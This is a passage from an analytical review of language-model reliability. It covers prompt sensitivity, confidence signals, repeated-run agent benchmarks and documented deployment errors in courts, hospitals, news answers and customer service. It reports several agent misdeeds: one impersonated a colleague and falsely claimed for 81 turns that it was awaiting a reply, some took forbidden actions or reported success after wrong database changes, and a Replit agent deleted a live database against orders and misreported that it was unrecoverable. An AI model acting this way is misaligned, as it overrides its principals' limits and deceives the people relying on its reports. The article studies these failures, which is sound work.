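The gradient, ∇, measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the state changes. Since a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, the difference between the prompts is at most about

‖∇log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the network moved equivalent prompts close together, this limit would be small and the prompts would have to produce similar probabilities. Image classifiers do something like this with pictures of the same kind of object. Liu and Chu looked for this clustering in 11 language models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that equivalent prompts moved apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the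 product of the distance and the gradient still rose.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A high limit allows a large difference without guaranteeing one, and a tangent is a poor approximation over long distances. The comparison with image classifiers is also uneven, because the researchers scaled every classifier vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they did not scale the language models' vectors, and part of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

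In a more direct, causal test, they ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the state from an equivalent prompt, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, so the probability typically differed by a factor of 12. The average difference fell to 1.66 when the state was replaced a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. It fell in all 11 models on all four benchmarks. The hidden state therefore carries the effect of the wording. But the test doesn't show why the states diverge, because copying one computation into another should make their results more alike whatever causes the difference.

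Liu and Chu also found that typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this to typing errors breaking words into different tokens. In all but two of the models, the template influenced the next token's score more than the question did. Some of their templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, but with the others a model might reasonably begin its reply with another word. A lower probability for the right letter therefore does not mean that the model's answer has changed. Hua and colleagues found the same problem with rigid grading.

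The analysis does not extend easily to current models. Six of the 11 models are GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have had no instruction tuning. Within each model family, a higher limit correlated with more inconsistent answers, but each family included only two or three models. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

### Missing signals and unused signals

A model that gives a false answer may have no internal sign that it lacks the fact, or may have such a sign and answer anyway. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found errors that fit the first explanation. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete and sorted the false answers by how much they depended on the name in the sentence. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and recording how much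 the model's probabilities changed. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an error that depends on the name, because Obama and Chicago often appear together. Giving "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston is closer to a blind guess.

In LLaMA, methods based on activations or confidence separated blind guesses from right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For name-driven errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, not far from chance. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the blind guesses but only 33% of the name-driven errors. The team disrupted different parts of the network and found that name-driven errors relied on the same parts as correct answers. They conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. This fits Claude's answer about Karpathy. Name-driven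 errors made up 16% of LLaMA's false answers, but about 29% for the subjects with the most-read Wikipedia pages, which people are more likely to ask about.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a network has no separate signal for a missing fact is therefore roughly right for this kind of error, but wrong for unfamiliar names, where a signal exists and changing it changes the answer. The second explanation fits some of those cases, and possibly some decisions by agents. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers predicted from activations whether a model needed a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Their predictions were much better than the model's own written reasoning, and the models often failed to use the tool. This is only a correlation, because a classifier can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

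A model that appears to ignore its confidence may still be using it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences abstention, and estimates the level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If that level is too low for the task, the model will act on its confidence and still answer too often, as the four commercial models in the open-rubric experiment did.

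The scientist questions fit neither explanation well, because the models had often learned the facts but failed to apply them. Having the models reason more or giving them profiles reduced those errors. A higher threshold for answering can reduce blind guesses, but it also withholds some right answers. It does little for name-driven errors, because the internal activity behind them resembles correct recall, so an operator needs an outside source to catch them. How current models' errors divide among these types is unknown, because the only commercial model whose internal activity these studies examined is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024.

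## Tests of agents run repeatedly on the same task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a single wrong step can ruin the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers on agents report only an average success rate, often from a single run. Running each task several times also shows how consistently an agent succeeds. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday office work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 84% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three.

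### How errors add up over many steps

An agent builds its later steps on its earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which had administrator access to the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

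If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, whatever happened before, its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 69 steps, the chance falls just below half. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this calculation as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

In practice, errors depend on one another. If each of the 20 steps goes wrong in 1% of all runs, the share of flawless runs can be anywhere from 80%, when no run contains two errors, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same runs. An early mistake tends to cause later ones, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs. The share of flawless runs may then be higher than the 82% expected if errors were independent, while the other runs go badly wrong. This fits the survey's conclusion that long runs tend to end either well or in serious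 failure.

An agent also completes more tasks if it can recover from mistakes. One that notices and repairs half of its mistakes in time has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step and completes 90% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs only a fifth of them, it completes 85%.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested whether agents could recover from their own mistakes on long desktop tasks. They collected 619 failed runs from six models, found the decisive mistake in each, and restored the computer to its state up to 25 steps after the mistake. The same model then continued without a hint. GPT-5.5 completed the task from 22% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 24%. Most of the mistakes produced no error message. They stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots,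 and no model recovered from a mistake made 25 steps earlier.

Agents often fail to correct an error even when evidence contradicts it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of older systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These rates understate how often agents correct themselves, because the team started from failed runs and so left out every mistake that an agent had already repaired. The percentages are also approximate, because the team used Claude to annotate the runs.

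### Success in every run

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more relevant when an agent runs unattended, because the result of the first run takes effect.

If an agent completes a task with probability p in independent runs, it succeeds in all k runs with probability p^k. An agent with an 80% success rate on every task therefore succeeds in all five runs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), which is its pass^5. Another agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average accuracy but a pass^5 of 80%.

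Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of repeatability that does not simply reward success. Their outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. The table shows the score for one task, with the chance of five successes in five runs.

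| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | Chance of success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score is informative only alongside accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed on every run in about a third of five-run tests and score 1, which raises its average score over many such tests to 0.49 instead of 0.36.

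### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from March 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also worked on 26 of the original 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the other 24. In these tasks, a simulated customer asks for a booking, a change or a refund, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

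The protocol called for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five times, made some tool calls fail, and changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and the quality of these confidence ratings. The researchers reported safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

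The team made two corrections between the preprint and the final paper. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's consistency figures are too low. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in an accessible directory or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both routes.

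The main finding is that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The next table compares GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku on the airline tasks, using results from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterparts for the other two models. All scores run from 0 to 1. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures. It is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

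| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. Success counts of 16, 47 and 62 out of 78 match the three accuracies exactly, while no whole number out of 130 rounds to any of them. The consistency scores then correspond to mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the table gives no firm evidence that consistency has improved on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks. Claude 3 Haiku scored nearly as well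 on consistency because it failed all three runs on at least 16 tasks.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But small models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time.

In Princeton's *Agent* results, GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. This score also covers the actions the model took and the resources it used. Across the models, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

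### Better calibration and higher accuracy

The confidence ratings account for more than four fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. They suggest that developers may be training for it, though the companies have not disclosed enough to confirm this.

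Higher accuracy alone could produce much of the improvement, even if agents became no better at detecting their own errors. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every airline task would have a calibration score of about 0.31 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, 0.70 at GPT-5.2's and 0.90 at GPT-5.5's. The actual scores were 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89.

Discrimination better indicates whether an operator can use the ratings to decide which results to check. It rose on the airline tasks but did not improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. For most models on the airline tasks, accepting only the most confident results was no better than accepting results at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which were only modestly able to pick out their successes.

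### Rewording the task

Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as

R = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Averaged over both benchmarks, Princeton's scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, and only two of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The newest models did somewhat better than older ones. Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers plausibly suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a small misreading may make no difference, while an agent searching the web may start a different search and carry the misunderstanding through every later step.

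A ratio of averages does not show individual changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 20 of the 26 airline tasks in their original wording. If rewording makes it fail five of those and complete five of the six it had missed, its accuracy is unchanged and R is 1, although ten results have changed. GPT-4.1's answers to single factual questions shifted in this way. GPT-5.5's perfect score on the airline tasks therefore means that its average accuracy did not fall, but rewording may still have changed the outcome for individual customers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a method better suited to detecting gains and losses on individual tasks. It runs each task repeatedly under both conditions and applies paired statistical tests.

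The cap at 1 introduces a smaller bias in the other direction. If rewording has no effect, chance will still make some results on the reworded tasks worse and others better, but the cap counts the better ones as no change.

Some paraphrases also changed the task. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and the only filter the team describes removed stray formatting and very short outputs. One task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. A paraphrase that lost a detail would make the task harder. The scores therefore mix sensitivity to wording with changes in difficulty.

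### Faults in the tools

Agents coped much better with technical faults than with rewording. When Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into 20% of tool calls, 12 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. The researchers call this result counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a more serious problem than an informal sentence.

The published outline of the fault-injection program suggests that the test was mild. After injecting a fault, the program itself retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases. If the experiment followed this outline, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. The result shows that agents tolerate occasional brief faults, but it provides little evidence about how they handle a tool that stays broken or a search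 that finds nothing.

### Newer models in business workflows

Princeton has not added the GPT-6 series to its tracker, but other teams have run newer models repeatedly. The largest of these tests is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and four universities, in which each model attempted each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks cover online retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks for a refund without giving all the details, and the agent has to ask for them, check the company's policy and update the right record. A program then checks the database for wrong, missing or extra changes.

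| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on well over twice as many tasks. Its failures fell on a smaller set of tasks, so its operator would have a better chance of identifying those tasks in advance. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so its pass@20 score would look impressive.

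Twenty successes in a row do not show that an agent will fail less than once in a hundred requests. An agent with a true success rate of 86% on a task still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 independent runs.

Li and colleagues sorted the failures by what went wrong in the record. On average across models, 80% involved tool errors, unmet conditions or unsuccessful lookups from which the agent did not recover. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. Some agents carried on as if the action had succeeded. These failures don't contradict the Princeton result, because an agent only has to try again after a brief timeout, but after searching for a booking under the wrong name it has to work out what to change. In another 10% of failures, the agent changed the database incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success.

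CoworkerBench tests whether agents know the limits of their authority. Barres and colleagues, at the company Mercor, placed agents in simulated organisations for one working day, with other language models playing the agents' coworkers. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and a run passes only if it meets every requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 68% of single runs. Of the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it passed 32 in some runs but not others.

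In one of these tasks, the agent acted as a television programme director whose schedule had changed. It rearranged the schedule and informed the staff correctly, but in two of the three runs it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it. In 16 of the 32 inconsistent tasks, the agent did something it was forbidden to do during a failed run, and repeating the task until the agent succeeded would not undo the damage.

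In the nine models tested at two reasoning settings, the higher setting reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced failures to avoid a forbidden action by only 10%.

The simulated colleagues also word their messages differently each time, so some of the variation between runs comes from them. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary office work. The gap between one success and repeated success is more informative than the pass rate, and it appears in other fields. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs rather than at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analysis in several stages, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right in all three attempts on one category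 of decisions.

### Whether greater capability makes these measures unnecessary

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, unless both are perfectly accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds would need no separate measurement of reliability, because it would also be consistent, robust and able to state its confidence correctly. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

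The objection to measuring consistency separately holds when an agent is nearly perfect, as on a simple task it completes 99.9% of the time. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy, the score is at least 0.96, so a separate measurement adds little, but at 80% it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The best models in these business tests are below 80%, and the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Kimi-K3 shows that such differences in consistency occur in practice.

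CoworkerBench provides weaker evidence that some faults do not shrink in step with general capability. Across 15 models, success on most requirements closely followed an index of general capability (correlation 0.87), but the correlation was only 0.30 for requirements to keep something confidential. The three strongest configurations still failed fewer of these requirements (31%) than the three weakest (48%). The result depends on 36 requirements that the researchers singled out after seeing the data. The difference between these requirements and the others was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the models used to select the tasks and two newer versions of those models. A test that accounted for the choice of requirement still found a difference across all 15 models.

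## Records of errors in deployed systems

Researchers who test an agent choose the tasks and grade every result. In ordinary use, an error enters the record only if somebody notices it and has a reason to report it. Lists of such incidents describe errors with real consequences, but they leave out the outputs that caused no trouble, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A few studies avoid this problem by grading a sample of outputs from a deployed product.

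### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case, citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case is in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes every decision he has located in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. A few entries cover suspected but unconfirmed AI use.

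| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 87 | – |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | 2.8 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The earliest total comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), and the other two for 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin added cases faster in 2026 than in 2025, but no faster between May and October than in the five months before. Some additions are older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the last column only roughly shows how often courts issue new decisions.

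Of the 1,492 US entries as of October 2026, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

This growth doesn't show that the models are getting worse. The number of recorded cases is

n × h × d × r,

where n is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, h is the share that reach a court with hallucinated material in them, d is the share of those that someone notices, and r is the share of noticed cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. US entries involving lawyers rose about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025. Five times as many AI-assisted filings and three times the rate of detection would be enough to produce that rise, with no change in h.

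eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a search for old cases can find only decisions that a court wrote at the time. If nobody noticed an invented citation in 2023, there is no decision to find. Many decisions that do exist are also out of reach, since, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, those of state trial courts often don't end up in searchable databases.

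It is hard to tell from the database which models are at fault. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries, the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These products usually search a legal database before they answer, which reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. Social Science Space found that the tools listed also include Grammarly, so a lawyer who only wanted proofreading could have got a false citation. A product's name also doesn't identify the model version or the prompt.

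Most entries don't end in a large penalty. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing in that case but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended another case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. In two federal appeals in 2026, the judges in one wrote that more candour would probably have led to a lighter penalty, and the judges in the other wrote that it might have. The size of a fine therefore reflects how a lawyer behaved after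 the discovery as well as the number of false citations.

The errors extend beyond case law to testimony. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal that included police testimony invented by ChatGPT. Checking testimony requires the trial record, while anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in minutes.

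A lawyer signed each of these filings and was responsible for checking it, so the cases show failed human review rather than unattended use. The errors were discovered because opposing parties gain from finding mistakes in a court filing and judges read the authorities it cites. Few business documents have readers with such strong reasons to check them.

### Summaries of patients' records

Hospital studies can measure error rates because researchers can compare each output with the patient's record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint of August 2026 in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a tool built into Epic's patient-record software. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system. The team built an automated detector that checks each claim in a summary for hallucinations.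 They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries, so they disagreed on nine. If the detector is equally accurate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be between about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 15%, if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to establish even that range firmly. The rate also counts trivial and dangerous hallucinations equally.

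The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science says it therefore ignored more than 94% of the record. It did leave out that share of the notes, but not necessarily of the facts in them, because hospital notes repeat one another and a good summary might need only a few. The figure indicates a high risk of omissions but doesn't measure how many important facts were missing.

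Other evidence suggests that omissions are common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. Most were positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, even though a missing fact is harder to notice than a false one. One of the hallucinations could have affected treatment. The summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe when it was recorded as moderate in the notes.

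Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of two versions the tool had generated for the same record. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the pairs. Some records may have gained new notes between versions, which would justify a change. Even so, a physician who relies on one version may get different information than a colleague who generates another.

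In the same study, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure looks high for a summary with about seven flagged claims, though Yesil Science presents it as a sign of distrust.

Human review does not reliably catch these errors. In a pilot of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports the concern that people trust polished text and overlook its mistakes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors failed to catch some AI errors before emergency discharge papers reached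 patients.

A ten-week pilot at Stanford, covering 384 discharges, was more encouraging. The system emailed a draft summary overnight to the doctor in charge, who could use, edit or ignore it. Doctors gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. According to Epocrates, the researchers concluded that such systems can be used with minimal safety risk. However, doctors can't report errors they overlook, and the summaries they chose to comment on may differ from the rest, so the true risk could be higher.

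*Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper by the vendor Idem Labs, states that Epic's chart summaries were used over 16 million times in June 2026, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Reports of errors could therefore have nearly tripled in those seven months even if the error rate stayed the same.

### Assistants' answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied the assistants that the public uses. Twenty-two broadcasters put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025, and journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented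 details, affected 20%. The 45% and 20% figures therefore both overstate how often the assistants made something up.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, and Gemini raised the overall figure to 45%. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the study the BBC published in February 2025 to 37%. The 37% is lower than the overall 45% because it covers only the BBC's part of the larger study.

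The broadcasters chose the questions, so the rates apply only to those questions. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025. Counting false claims would miss some failures. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes newer audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but still fail on context and judgement, sometimes making conspiracy theories seem legitimate.

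Newsroom editors can catch AI errors before publication, though Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list in *AI in journalism* of cases in which they did not. When people ask an AI assistant for news directly, no editor checks the answer. According to the EBU, 7% of people who follow the news online use AI assistants for it, including 15% of those under 25.

### Invented references in research and consulting

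In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on an automated welfare compliance system, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Some accounts, including the Taiwanese article *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), say Deloitte refunded the whole A$440,000.

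The same article describes two other cases. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, checked a KPMG report about AI agents and found that only 5 of its 45 citations pointed correctly to a source. The others were misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify, and KPMG withdrew the report. EY also withdrew a report that contained false footnotes. These cases show that invented references can get through review at large firms, but nobody has checked a random sample of consulting reports to measure how often this happens.

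Error rates are easier to calculate for academic papers. In January 2026, GPTZero announced that it had scanned all 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers, even though authors and reviewers had read them. This figure is a minimum, because a scan for nonexistent references misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain. In the HalluHard tests, that kind of error was more common than invented references once the models could search the web.

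### Answers and actions with no reviewer

Air Canada's chatbot made the best-known early error by a system that answered customers directly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers and that the correct policy was on its website. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

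The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's error, but the case is weak evidence about language models. The conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used older technology, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked.

In a 2026 case in Munich, a publishing house and its subsidiary sued Google over AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers that appear above its search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the publisher complained about a search on 20 January for its name together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions and changing its name to avoid identification. The same search six days later produced a different text with a new accusation, that the publisher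 billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls. The publisher argued that the AI had mixed in information about other, unconnected companies.

The publisher's lawyers complained about the error by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

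On 28 May, the court barred Google from repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains the reasoning. A search engine that just lists links becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But an AI overview combines its sources into statements that appear in none of them, so the court treated those statements as Google's own. It also rejected the defence that users should check the answer themselves. The decision is an interim injunction, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno notes that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other laws, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

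If these rulings stand, an operator in Germany can't avoid liability by leaving readers to check the output. The courts were deciding who was responsible, so they didn't have to decide how often the systems were wrong. Google says the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate, but even if that is true, a large number could still be false because it handles so many searches.

Agents can also do damage directly. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent he was using to build an application had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from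 live ones. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in a prompt because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it.

Lemkin published what happened as it unfolded, which few customers do. Open's *AI hallucination examples*, a vendor's list of 12 well-known cases, acknowledges that most hallucinations "happen quietly". Larger collections also miss errors that go unreported. The Taiwanese article cites an analysis by the company ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in businesses. Fewer than 10% were related to hallucination, while 31.1% were breakdowns in carrying out a task or passing it to a person. Hallucinations could still be numerous despite their low share of recorded failures, because customers will complain when a request goes nowhere but may never find out that a plausible answer was false.

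### Users' concerns

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 people in 159 countries, in 70 languages, what they want from AI and what worries them about it. Unreliability was the most common concern. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that 27% mentioned hallucinations, 22% mentioned job losses and the loss of human autonomy, and about 16% mentioned a decline in critical thinking. One participant reported losing many hours of work to hallucinations and called them "a disaster".

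The survey covered only people who use Claude and agreed to an interview, so it doesn't represent the public, and its size can't correct for that. It also measures worry about errors instead of how often they occur. Someone may mention hallucinations after reading about a lawyer's fine, and someone who has received many false answers without noticing may not mention them at all. Still, the respondents use the technology, and more of them worried about errors than about losing a job.

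### Little evidence on wording

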